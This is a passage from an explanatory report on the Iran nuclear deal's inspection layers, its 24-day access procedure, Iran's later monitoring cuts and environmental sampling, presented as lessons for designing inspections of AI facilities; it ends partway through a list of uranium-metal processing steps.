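# The Iran nuclear deal's 24-day access procedure, Iran's later cuts to monitoring, and what both imply for inspecting AI facilities

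## What inspectors could ask of Iran, and under which agreement

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and closer inspection of it, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran concluded the agreement in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also took part. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for checking Iran's compliance. It is the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities and reports to a 35-member Board of Governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes the deal as effectively no longer in force. The United States left in 2018, Iran stopped the extra monitoring in 2021, and the IAEA stopped almost all the remaining inspections after the attacks of June 2025 and February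 2026.

People who design international agreements on AI study this case because inspecting data centres, like inspecting nuclear sites, would mean entering places that a government might prefer to hide. Iran has a long, well-documented record with two measures they might borrow, a fixed deadline for access and monitoring that a state accepts voluntarily and can later end.

Inspectors in Iran worked under a 1974 safeguards agreement, an Additional Protocol that Iran signed in 2003, and measures found only in the JCPOA. The second and third each gave inspectors additional rights but rested on a weaker commitment than the one before.

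### Enrichment, breakout time and continuity of knowledge

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers link many of them into cascades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons designers want roughly 90%. The JCPOA limited Iran to 3.67%, and by May 2025 Iran had produced uranium enriched to about 60%.

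Inspectors put much of their effort into counting centrifuges and weighing uranium gas because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for a bomb. Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the work of turning that uranium into a weapon. It shrinks as the state installs more or better centrifuges and as its stockpile grows or becomes more enriched.

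Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken record, from cameras, seals and visits, that lets inspectors account for items without recounting everything. Inspectors don't need to open a container and measure its contents again if its seal is intact and the camera facing it never stopped. After a three-month camera outage they do, and for some items no later measurement can replace the missing record.

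### The safeguards agreement of 1974

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on Iranian territory or under Iranian control, and applies as long as Iran remains in the treaty.

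The agreement works like a financial audit. Iran keeps records of its uranium and plutonium and sends reports. Inspectors compare the reports with the records and take measurements. The difficulty is that the accounting starts with what Iran declares. On a routine inspection, inspectors may see only the records and agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The agreement does not cover mining or ore processing.

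The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for most other plants. It may also make some routine visits unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. Iran can object to individual inspectors, but if repeated objections impede inspections, the Board considers the matter. Routine inspections of a reactor may take up at most one sixth of one inspector's working year.

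A set of technical annexes, the subsidiary arrangements, fixes the details, including when Iran must give the IAEA design information for a new facility. The original wording required it 180 days before Iran brought in nuclear material. Modified Code 3.1, which Iran accepted in February 2003, requires it as soon as the state decides to build. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the old rule, and it later argued that it had therefore broken no obligation by building the Fordow enrichment plant without telling the IAEA until September 2009. The Congressional Research Service finds this argument weak, because under the safeguards agreement Iran and the IAEA can change the arrangements together, but neither has a right to suspend them alone. In March 2009, however, the IAEA's legal adviser called Iran's withholding of design information for two reactors "inconsistent with"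 its obligations but said it was difficult to conclude that this alone breached the safeguards agreement.

In this layer, the special inspection is the main tool for places that Iran has not declared. The IAEA may seek one when it considers that the information Iran has provided, including its explanations, is not enough for the agency to do its job. The two sides must then consult at once, and access to an additional location requires Iran's agreement. If Iran refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to a three-member arbitral tribunal whose decisions bind both sides. If the Board decides that action is "essential and urgent", it can call on Iran to act without waiting for a tribunal. The Board can also report Iran to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

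None of these steps sets a deadline for inspectors to be inside the building. The only deadline in the dispute procedure gives the parties thirty days to name arbitrators. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that the IAEA has largely avoided special inspections because people regarded them as confrontational. Member states also disagree about how far the IAEA's rights extend at places that may have no nuclear material. Enforcement under this layer has generally been slow. For example, an Iranian exile group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006.

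### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, much of it at locations normally off-limits to them. The IAEA spent several years working out what it could fix with its existing powers. According to IAEA guidance, the existing safeguards agreements allowed it to require design information earlier and to take environmental samples (swiping surfaces or collecting soil to find microscopic traces of nuclear material). It needed new legal authority to get information about a country's whole fuel cycle, "from mines to nuclear waste", and access to all of it. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provided that authority for states willing to sign.

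A state that applies the Protocol must also declare its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment equipment, trade in specified items, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also admit inspectors at short notice, on visits called complementary access. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the standard notice as 24 hours, including for "any location specified by the Agency". Inspectors who are already on a nuclear site for another inspection can visit a different building there with two hours' notice.

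This falls short of access "anywhere, tomorrow". When the IAEA has a question about an undeclared location, it must normally give the state a chance to resolve it before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors who get in start by taking environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results don't settle the question, and anything more needs the state's consent. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs how the drafters arrived at these rules. South Korea wanted questions to arise only from the state's own declarations and from earlier visits. The IAEA's staff objected that this would shut out public sources, nobody backed the proposal, and the IAEA kept the right to act on all the information it has. That right mattered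 a great deal for Iran, because foreign intelligence services had first detected the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

The Protocol has no procedure for an outright refusal. If a state is "unable" to give access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay, at adjacent locations or by other means. The text sets no firmer deadline than "without delay". A state that wants to stall can propose other means and discuss them for a long time, and the IAEA's remedy is again to report to the Board.

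Under managed access, a state may restrict what inspectors see at sensitive places to protect secrets or meet safety rules, for instance by covering equipment or steering them around a room, as long as they can still answer the question that brought them. Iran and the IAEA disagreed even before the JCPOA about whether this applied to Iran's military sites. In May 2015 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that the agency requested access to military sites in other countries when it had reason to, "so why not Iran?" A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation called this Amano's own interpretation. Tasnim News Agency's *IAEA to Access Non-Nuclear Sites within Framework of Additional Protocol* (2015) reported Iran's position that the Protocol allows managed access for sampling but does not provide for inspections of military sites. Yet Hibbs records that in early 2004, soon after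 Iran signed the Protocol, inspectors used complementary access at several Iranian sites, including military ones, and found equipment for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel.

Iran has never ratified its Additional Protocol. It applied the terms voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015). In the JCPOA, Iran promised to apply the Protocol provisionally and seek ratification later. A state can normally end provisional application by giving notice.

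### The measures that existed only in the JCPOA

The top layer of measures went beyond anything the IAEA could ask of an ordinary state. Annex I of the deal, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* reproduces in full, lists these measures and sets a term in years for most of them.

| What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|
| Regular access to the relevant buildings at the Natanz enrichment site, daily if the IAEA asked | 15 years |
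| Online monitors that measure enrichment levels continuously, and electronic seals that report their own status to inspectors | 15 years or longer |
| A long-term IAEA presence, with long-term visas and 130 to 150 approved inspectors | 15 years or longer |
| Continuous monitoring of centrifuges in storage | 15 years |
| An inventory of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, with surveillance of these parts and of the machines that make them | 20 years |
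| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate, whether Iran produced it or bought it | 25 years |

In the last two rows, a rotor tube is the part of a centrifuge that spins, and bellows are flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. These rows address a gap in the safeguards agreement, which tracks nuclear material and so largely excludes empty centrifuges and ore that has not yet reached a conversion plant. Anyone building a secret enrichment plant would need both centrifuges and ore. By monitoring centrifuge parts and ore, inspectors could hope to detect a hidden plant if some went missing from the sites they monitored.

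*Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, rates the checks at declared sites highly but is much more cautious about the rest. The IAEA might be unable to confirm that Iran had declared every centrifuge. Iran's missile programme used some of the same machines and materials as centrifuge production, such as flow-forming machines and high-quality carbon fibre, and Iran did not have to declare the ones used for missiles or open them to inspection. Electronic monitors could also send their readings only to inspectors at the nuclear site, not directly to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

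Inspectors had daily access to Natanz, which left little room for argument about how much notice they had to give there. For undeclared locations, the JCPOA added a timetable that the older agreements lacked. Once the IAEA asked for access, Iran and the other participants had up to 24 days to settle the matter. A refusal could lead to the return of UN sanctions through a procedure known as snapback. These rules applied "without prejudice" to the older agreements, so the IAEA could still ask for complementary access or a special inspection instead.

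Iran called the JCPOA's additional monitoring measures voluntary, and most had an end date from the start. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop carrying them out, along with the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The safeguards agreement stayed in force. The Security Council had declared in Resolution 2231 that nothing in the JCPOA should set a precedent for any other state.

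### Timeline, 2002–2026

Most of the dates come from the Congressional Research Service. The Protocol's signing date comes from Iran Watch's *IAEA Announces Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards* (2003).

- August 2002: An Iranian exile group reveals nuclear sites that Iran had not declared.
- 18 December 2003: Iran signs the Additional Protocol and applies it without ratifying it.
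- February 2006: The IAEA Board reports Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stops applying the Protocol.
- 14 July 2015: Iran and six other states conclude the JCPOA.
- 16 January 2016: The deal takes effect, earlier UN sanctions end, and Iran applies the Protocol again.
- 8 May 2018: The United States announces that it is leaving the JCPOA.
- 23 February 2021: Iran stops applying the Protocol, modified Code 3.1 and the JCPOA-only measures.
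- June 2022: At Iran's request, the IAEA removes its JCPOA cameras and other monitoring equipment.
- June 2025: The Board finds Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, Israel attacks the next day, the United States joins on 21 June, and the IAEA withdraws its inspectors.
- 27 September 2025: Snapback restores the earlier UN sanctions.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attack Iran again, and the IAEA stops almost all inspections.
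- 29 September 2026: The Congressional Research Service updates its account and still describes almost all inspections as stopped.

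## The 24-day access procedure, step by step

Paragraphs 74 to 78 of Annex I set out the JCPOA's access procedure, in a section headed "Access" and usually known as Section Q. The procedure sets deadlines for access to places Iran had not declared. The safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol had no such deadlines.

*Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) points out that the IAEA was not a party to the deal. It could ask for access, but if Iran refused, governments took over through the Joint Commission, whose eight participants (Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the UK, the US and the EU) settled disputes under the JCPOA.

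### From the first question to day 24

Under paragraph 74, the IAEA must make every request in good faith, respect Iran's sovereign rights and ask for no more than it needs to do its job. It may not aim a request at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities.

Suppose that in early 2017 the IAEA receives satellite photographs of a warehouse outside Qom and a tip from an intelligence service that someone is storing centrifuges there. Under paragraph 75, the IAEA must first tell Iran its concerns and the reasons for them, and ask for an explanation. It sends its questions on 1 March. Iran answers three weeks later that the building holds pump parts, asks what evidence the IAEA has, and sends an inventory in April. This exchange has no deadline and does not count towards the 24 days.

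If the explanation doesn't resolve the IAEA's concerns, paragraph 76 allows the agency to request access. It must give its reasons in writing and "make available relevant information". It may visit only to check that the place has no undeclared nuclear material and no activities that break the deal. The IAEA sends its request for access to the warehouse on 1 May, which starts the 24-day period.

Under paragraph 77, Iran may now propose another way to answer the question. It might offer to bring the stored equipment to a declared site for inspectors to examine. The IAEA must give the offer "due and prompt consideration" but doesn't have to accept it. If it accepts and the arrangement answers the question, the case ends without an inspector entering the warehouse.

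Paragraph 78 sets the deadlines. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days from the written request, until 15 May, to reach an agreement. If they fail, Iran consults the members of the Joint Commission and can still settle with the IAEA. If they still can't agree, the members advise Iran on what to do, either by consensus or with five votes out of eight. The consultation and any action by the members may take no more than seven days in total, so they must finish by 22 May. *JCPOA Annex IV*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), requires a meeting on an access dispute within three calendar days of a member's request, compared with a week for ordinary business. If the United States asks on 15 May, the members must meet by 18 May, which leaves four days to vote. Iran then has three days, until 25 May (day 24), to carry out what they advised.

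Twenty-four days is the maximum. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, a paper by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), which supported the deal, estimated that the United States could shorten the process to 18 days because the Commission could vote as soon as its week began.

One route through paragraph 78 could take longer. The 14-day limit applies when the two sides fail to reach an arrangement. If they reach one that doesn't settle the question, the case also goes to the Commission, but the text doesn't limit how long the arrangement may run. If the IAEA agrees on 10 May to examine equipment at another site, and Iran takes six weeks to deliver it, the Commission won't take up the warehouse until late June. The IAEA could guard against this by refusing any offer without an end date.

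### Five votes out of eight

The Joint Commission normally decided by consensus, which gave Iran a veto, but access disputes were the exception and needed only five votes in favour. Each participant had one vote, and abstaining or missing the meeting had the same effect as voting no. There was no quorum, so Iran could not stop a vote by staying away.

The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU together held exactly the five votes needed. Chin and Lincy (2015) observed in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* that Iran, China and Russia could not block an inspection unless a Western member joined them. Western governments intended this, according to Alterman's *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, an analysis for an Israeli research institute. But if any one of the five, such as Germany, had abstained, the request would have failed.

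After the United States left in May 2018, a request still needed five votes because the threshold was a fixed number, but only seven members remained and four of them were Western. In practice the Europeans needed Russia or China. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions as if it were still a participant. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that the Joint Commission rejected this at the start of September because the Trump administration had withdrawn from the deal, and EA WorldView quoted the joint statement in which the remaining states denied that the United States was a "participant State". That dispute was about sanctions, but participant status also mattered for access requests because Annex IV gave votes only to participants.

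No published evidence suggests that the participants ever lowered the five-vote threshold. Annex IV allowed the Commission to modify its own procedures only by consensus, so Iran would have had to agree to make itself easier to outvote. The five-vote rule was also in paragraph 78, outside those procedures. Because the Commission's work was confidential by default, the public record can't rule out a private understanding.

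A dispute in June 2020 gives some idea of how a Joint Commission vote might have gone after 2018. Iran was refusing the IAEA access to two places where inspectors suspected past nuclear work, and the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) proposed a resolution at the IAEA's Board urging Iran to cooperate. The Board passed it by 25 votes to 2, with seven abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran*. Russia and China voted against it. Russia's ambassador urged Iran and the IAEA to settle the matter but called the resolution "counterproductive", Responsible Statecraft (2020) reported. The Europeans won easily without Russia and China on the 35-member Board, but the same positions in the Joint Commission would have left them one vote short.

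Russia and China still sided with Iran five years later. In September 2025 they tried to extend sanctions relief by six months, but their resolution won only four votes in the Security Council (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). In October they joined Iran in telling the IAEA that its monitoring and reporting under the deal should end (Iran International, *Iran, Russia, China question IAEA’s mandate after end of UN resolution*, 2025).

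### What the wording left open

Critics focused first on the exchange of questions before the clock starts. In *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?*, Fradkin and Libby imagined Iran asking what had prompted the IAEA's concern, saying it needed time to send specialists to a remote site, and then answering in stages, seeking clarification before each one. Alterman thought the deal's general promise of good faith put some outer limit on delay, since Iran would plainly break that promise by staying silent for ten years. A delay of some months, with a plausible reason for each week, would be much harder to call a breach. The Belfer Center chapter *Inspections and Monitoring* calls the procedure "24-day (plus)" for this reason.

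The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the concerns in paragraph 76 are the IAEA's, and the IAEA may request access if they remain. Fradkin and Libby object that the deal doesn't specify who judges whether Iran's explanations are good enough, but the most natural reading is that the IAEA does. On that reading, the agency could end the correspondence and request access whenever it chose. If Iran gave no explanation at all, it might argue that the condition for a request had not been met, though few governments would find that persuasive.

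The verb "advise" in paragraph 78 is a more serious problem. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said in PBS's *Iran nuclear deal deserves 'responsible' analysis, says Kerry* that "we can literally order inspections", and NIAC called the Commission's decisions binding. The text supports neither claim well. Annex IV also uses "advise" for access disputes, but it has the Commission "review and approve" other matters, such as Iran's larger hot cells, the shielded chambers where technicians handle radioactive material. The drafters evidently used stronger wording when they wanted it. Hibbs and Persbo concluded that the other powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do.

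Fradkin and Libby went further, arguing that because paragraph 78 first mentions "necessary means agreed between Iran and the IAEA", Iran could claim that its three days to comply don't begin until it has agreed to something. This seems strained, because the members give their advice when Iran and the IAEA have not agreed, and the paragraph then has Iran carry out the necessary means within three days. Still, five members could have settled for interviews or documents instead of entry.

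In practice, the advice carried weight because any participant could treat Iran's refusal to follow it as a breach and start the process that led back to UN sanctions. Iran would have been weighing that threat, and the legal distinction between being "advised" and "ordered" by five governments would have mattered much less.

Commentators also disagreed about military sites. Alterman wrote that the process denies inspectors all access to what Iran considers military sites. That overstates paragraph 74, which restricts the purpose of a request but not the location. *Inspections and Monitoring* reads the procedure as covering any facility in Iran, including military ones. Wendy Sherman, the lead US negotiator, gave the same reading in August 2015, when she testified that suspicious undeclared sites would not be "off limits", in the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *The Implications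 of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016). But paragraph 74 would have given Iran grounds to object. If the warehouse outside Qom stood inside a missile base, Iranian officials could say that the request was really aimed at the missiles, or that it went beyond the minimum necessary. Section Q doesn't pause the deadlines for such objections, so the Commission's members would have had to deal with them within their seven days.

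The duty to share reasons and information also created a problem with intelligence services, the most likely source of any tip about a hidden site. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* warns that they might stop helping inspectors if the IAEA had to pass their evidence to Iran. It also objects that inspectors would need evidence to enter a place where they hoped to find evidence. The deal did not define how much information was "relevant". In the warehouse case, the IAEA could share the photographs without mentioning the informant, but the photographs alone might show only a roof and some trucks. The Belfer chapter adds that a government might prefer to keep quiet, watch the site and perhaps sabotage it.

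### After a refusal, and why the totals differ

On the Carnegie Endowment's (2015) reading, Iran would have broken the agreement if inspectors were still outside the warehouse on day 25. Sanctions could then return, but not that day, because the complaining government would first have to go through the general dispute process in paragraph 36 of the main text.

That process also starts in the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers then have 15 days. A three-member advisory board, with one member appointed by each side and one independent, can consider the case alongside the ministers or instead of them. Its opinion is not binding, and the Commission has up to five more days to consider it. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied and considers the breach significant, it may stop carrying out its own commitments or notify the UN Security Council.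 Under paragraph 37, UN sanctions return after another 30 days unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

In the warehouse case, if a complaint were filed on 25 May, the Commission's review would end on 9 June and the ministers' review on 24 June. The complaint could reach the Security Council on 29 June, and sanctions would return at the end of 29 July.

In the summer of 2015, people quoted very different totals for this process, partly because they were counting days to different events. Here are the main totals, along with the 59 days the deal's text gives for reaching the Security Council.

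| Days from the written request | How they add up | Where the count ends |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14 + 7 + 3 | Iran's deadline to comply |
| 54 (Bipartisan Policy Center) | 24 + 30 | Referral to the Security Council, without the last 5 days |
| 59 (paragraphs 36 and 78) | 24 + 35 | Referral to the Security Council |
| 63 (Fradkin and Libby) | probably 14 + 7 + 7 + 30 + 5 | Referral to the Security Council |
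| 78 (Fradkin and Libby) | probably 14 + 7 + 7 + 45 + 5 | Referral to the Security Council |
| About 89 | 24 + 35 + 30 | Return of UN sanctions |

The Bipartisan Policy Center left out the Commission's final five days. Fradkin and Libby didn't show their calculation, but they appear to have counted the Commission's first week twice, once for consultation and once for advice, although paragraph 78 allows seven days for consultation and action together. They also appear to have left out Iran's three days to comply. Correcting both errors changes their lower figure from 63 days to 59. Their higher figure, 78 days, also includes 15 extra days because it puts the ministers and the advisory board one after the other, while paragraph 36 lets them work in parallel and calls the result a "30-day process". Removing those 15 days and making the same two corrections brings the higher figure to 59 days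 too.

The figure of about 89 days comes from adding the two procedures. In Fox News' *Inspection policy lined out in Iran deal raising questions*, a supporter of the deal described sanctions returning 65 days after a violation, which is the 35 days in paragraph 36 plus the 30 in paragraph 37. If the violation is a refusal of access, the 24 days in Section Q are added to those 65.

None of the totals includes the untimed exchange at the start, and participants could extend both the Commission's 15 days and the ministers' 15 days by consensus. Fradkin and Libby's broader estimate, that three months or more might pass from the IAEA's first question, is therefore more reasonable than their arithmetic. All these counts end with a penalty, so on day 89 Iran would be under sanctions again, but the inspectors might still not have been let into the warehouse.

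Alterman pointed out that the JCPOA did not require a state to finish the access procedure before complaining. A state that believed Iran was cheating could start with paragraph 36 and reach the Security Council sooner, in 35 days. But it would have no findings from inspectors, and would have to persuade other governments with its own intelligence.

### Three places where a request could fail

In an analysis written before September 2016, Alterman found that the IAEA, Iran or the other powers could stop an inspection that ought to happen.

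Only the IAEA could start the procedure. If the United States suspected the warehouse and the IAEA's director general did not, there would be no request. The agency could also accept a weak alternative from Iran. Alterman thought that commentators had paid too little attention to this risk, and much of his paper is about how governments might manage it. The Board appoints the director general for four years by a two-thirds vote, so governments could back a sympathetic candidate. They could also use their funding as leverage, since the United States was responsible for more than 25% of the IAEA's budget for 2016, and the six powers together for nearly half. Alterman doesn't dwell on the drawback that this kind of pressure would make it easier for Iran to dismiss a request as an American one.

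In the June 2020 dispute, at least, the IAEA was willing to ask for access, so that was not the weak point. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board openly that Iran was refusing to cooperate, and the E3 resolution followed.

Iran could delay its answers or refuse. The remedy was the threat to end the deal, but Alterman reports doubts that this threat would remain effective. Iran would get much of the benefit of sanctions relief in the early years, and the return of UN sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed. Hibbs and Persbo thought Iran might take more risks as more sanctions were lifted, or might behave carefully towards the end so that the remaining restrictions expired on schedule.

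The other powers could fail to produce five votes. If a state wanted an inspection and couldn't persuade four others, the deal gave it no remedy except to leave. Alterman expected the bargaining to spread to whatever else the governments wanted from one another. When he wrote, the worry was that European governments would protect their companies' new business in Iran. After the United States withdrew in 2018, even a united Europe fell short of five votes.

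The severity of the penalty made all three failures more likely. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that if the only real answer to a refusal was to bring back every UN sanction, and probably end the deal, inspectors would hesitate to press a doubtful case: "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed." The June 2020 dispute partly supports this. The E3 pushed for access at the IAEA Board but also warned that a return of UN sanctions would have "serious adverse consequences", as Rising reported for the Associated Press. They wanted inspectors in the buildings and wanted to keep the deal, but Section Q gave them no smaller penalty to use.

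### The demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections

Many American politicians had expected something much simpler. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, collected their statements in *The Iranian Nuclear-Inspection Charade*, an article for the Wall Street Journal. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted inspectors to "go anywhere, anytime", and Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, asked for the same. The Obama administration apparently did too. In April 2015 Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, said "We expect to have anywhere, anytime access." Ben Rhodes, a White House adviser, used the phrase that month about "nuclear facilities", and access to those is closer to the daily access that inspectors later had at Natanz.

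On 14 July, the day the talks ended, President Obama promised access "where necessary, when necessary". Three days later, Kerry told PBS that in years of negotiation "we never had a discussion about anywhere/anytime". He argued that no country accepts such a rule, and the only example he could think of was Iraq after the invasion. The Jerusalem Post's *US official* quotes Sherman telling Israeli reporters that "anywhere/anytime" had become "popular rhetoric", and that people understood it to mean guaranteed access whenever the IAEA could justify it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, answered that these "instant" inspections would take place 24 days after the request.

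Kerry was right about normal practice. Hibbs and Persbo also say the IAEA carried out nearly unlimited inspections only in Iraq, after its defeat in the Gulf War. But Moniz had raised the expectation of such inspections, and Sherman's "guaranteed" was too strong for a procedure that depended on five votes and whose outcome was advice.

Tobey thought both camps were arguing about the wrong thing. He argued that Iran is too large, and its government too experienced at deceiving inspectors, for them to find hidden work by visiting random places. To know where to look, they would first need a complete declaration of what Iran had done, and the invoices, laboratory notes and scientists to check it against. He also observed that a government with an army can always keep inspectors out, whatever it has signed. His argument weighs strongly against treating speed as the main test of an inspection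 system. It applies less well to cases like the warehouse, where the address is already known and a shorter deadline would plainly help.

Obama also called the arrangement permanent, but Chin and Lincy pointed out the same day that the access procedure was due to last 15 years. Only the Additional Protocol had no time limit in the deal. Iran stopped applying both the procedure and the Protocol in February 2021, about five years after they took effect.

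### How other inspection rights compare

Three comparisons are useful. Two come from the IAEA's older powers, and the third is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997.

| Procedure | Notice | Longest delay before entry | Who can block it | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA Section Q | Untimed questions, then a written request | 24 days from the request | Iran by refusing, or four of the eight members by withholding votes | None publicly known |
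| Additional Protocol, complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours for inspectors already on a nuclear site | No limit if the state is "unable" to give access | The state | Routine, including in Iran |
| Special inspection | Immediate consultation | No limit | The state, subject to the IAEA Board | Twice: Romania in 1992, and North Korea in 1993, which refused |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | About 5 days | Three quarters of the Executive Council | None in the first 25 years |

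Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection in another member state. It doesn't have to convince the inspectorate first, whereas a government seeking an inspection under Section Q had to convince the IAEA. Once the inspectors reach the country, the state has 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. Its officials may still cover equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors enter.

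Supporters of an inspection needed five of the eight votes in the JCPOA's Joint Commission, whereas under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. A state with a few allies could block an inspection under the JCPOA's rule but has almost no chance of doing so under the Convention's. Yet governments did not use this much stronger right for at least a quarter of a century. A likely reason is the risk of publicly accusing another state and then finding nothing, which is close to the Bipartisan Policy Center's worry about the shed.

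An access dispute without a deadline can go very badly. North Korea refused the special inspection requested in 1993 and within weeks announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Section Q gave the IAEA a deadline and a penalty, which it had lacked in that case. Kerry told PBS that no other agreement had such a way of resolving a standoff. He was right about nuclear inspections, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already had a faster deadline. It did not have sanctions that would return automatically if a state refused access.

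## What a delay lets a state remove from a site

Iran could easily have emptied a warehouse in 24 days. In the summer of 2015, supporters and critics of the JCPOA argued about whether Iran could also have removed every sign of what the warehouse had held. The answer depends largely on environmental sampling, because inspectors who arrive after the equipment is gone can still test the dust for traces of what was there.

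### How environmental sampling works

An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth, seals the cloth in a bag and sends it for analysis. Laboratory staff search the cloth for uranium particles and measure the particles' isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. According to *Ex-IAEA Official Uses Misleading Claims to Attack Iran Deal*, a Truthout article from the 2015 debate, the IAEA's laboratory could identify a trillionth of a gram of uranium.

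That much uranium oxide makes a speck about half a micrometre across. Spilling a milligram of very fine powder could release a billion such specks, and a cleaning crew that removed 99.9999% of them would leave about a thousand. Stephan Vogt, who headed the laboratory, said in 2013, "You cannot get rid of them by cleaning." The specks drift into ducts, lodge in cracks and travel on shoes.

The isotopes show what kind of uranium it was. A share of uranium-235 above the natural 0.7% means someone enriched it, and a lower share means it is depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors, so a particle containing it comes at least partly from used reactor fuel. Analysts can also tell from a particle's chemistry and shape whether it came from soil or an industrial process. The IAEA calls processed uranium "anthropogenic", or man-made,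 even when its mix of isotopes is natural.

According to the Arms Control Association, three or four laboratories check the same samples, and all must get matching results before the IAEA treats a finding as positive or negative. Matching results confirm what is on the cloth but not how it got there. In a few cases, inspectors have carried in particles on their clothes from an earlier inspection elsewhere.

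A particle proves that uranium reached the spot, but it doesn't prove who brought it or indicate where the rest is now. Simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer, or testing detonators with ordinary explosives, uses no uranium and so leaves nothing for these laboratories to measure.

### The argument of 2015

Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, based his case on experiments. In Politico's *Moniz: Test results back up assurances on Iran deal* (2015), he said his department had worked with very limited quantities of uranium and had then tried and failed to remove the traces. Speaking only about work with nuclear materials, he thought it "essentially impossible" for Iran to do such work and be confident three weeks later that it had removed the evidence.

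In *Testimony on ‘The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing’* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, agreed that Iran could not erase a large facility in three weeks without leaving traces. But he expected it to cheat on a small scale, for instance in a workshop making uranium parts for a weapon. He also worried about weapons research that needs no nuclear material. The JCPOA banned certain detonation systems and computer models of nuclear explosions, but inspectors would find both extremely hard to check for. Heinonen told a Washington audience that Iran would have "four weeks to redecorate the room", according to Truthout.

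In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, David Albright (2015), president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, told senators what he thought Iran could hide in 24 days. He thought it could probably move and disguise weapons-related explosive tests, a small centrifuge factory, or an enrichment plant with up to a few hundred advanced centrifuges, if Iran had designed the plant for quick removal and contained its dust. He thought it would struggle to hide thousands of centrifuges, large-scale uranium conversion, a reactor, a reprocessing plant, or explosive tests that used natural uranium as a stand-in for the bomb's core. Albright took no position on whether Congress should support the deal.

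Albright's main reason was that Iran had practised cleaning up sites. In earlier cases it had not expected to be caught, and it had worked slowly because it had little to lose by delay. A state that knew it had 24 days would plan to finish in that time. As far as his institute could find out, the 24-day figure was a compromise between Iran, which demanded three months, and other negotiators, who demanded a few days at most.

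The fullest reply to the small-workshop argument came the following year from Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector. Kelley (2016), in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, went through the steps needed to turn enriched uranium gas into metal parts for a bomb:

- Chemists reduce the gas to a powder known as green salt, mix it with magnesium chips and heat it in a strong steel vessel. The reaction produces a rough lump of metal, along with contaminated slag and a contaminated vessel.
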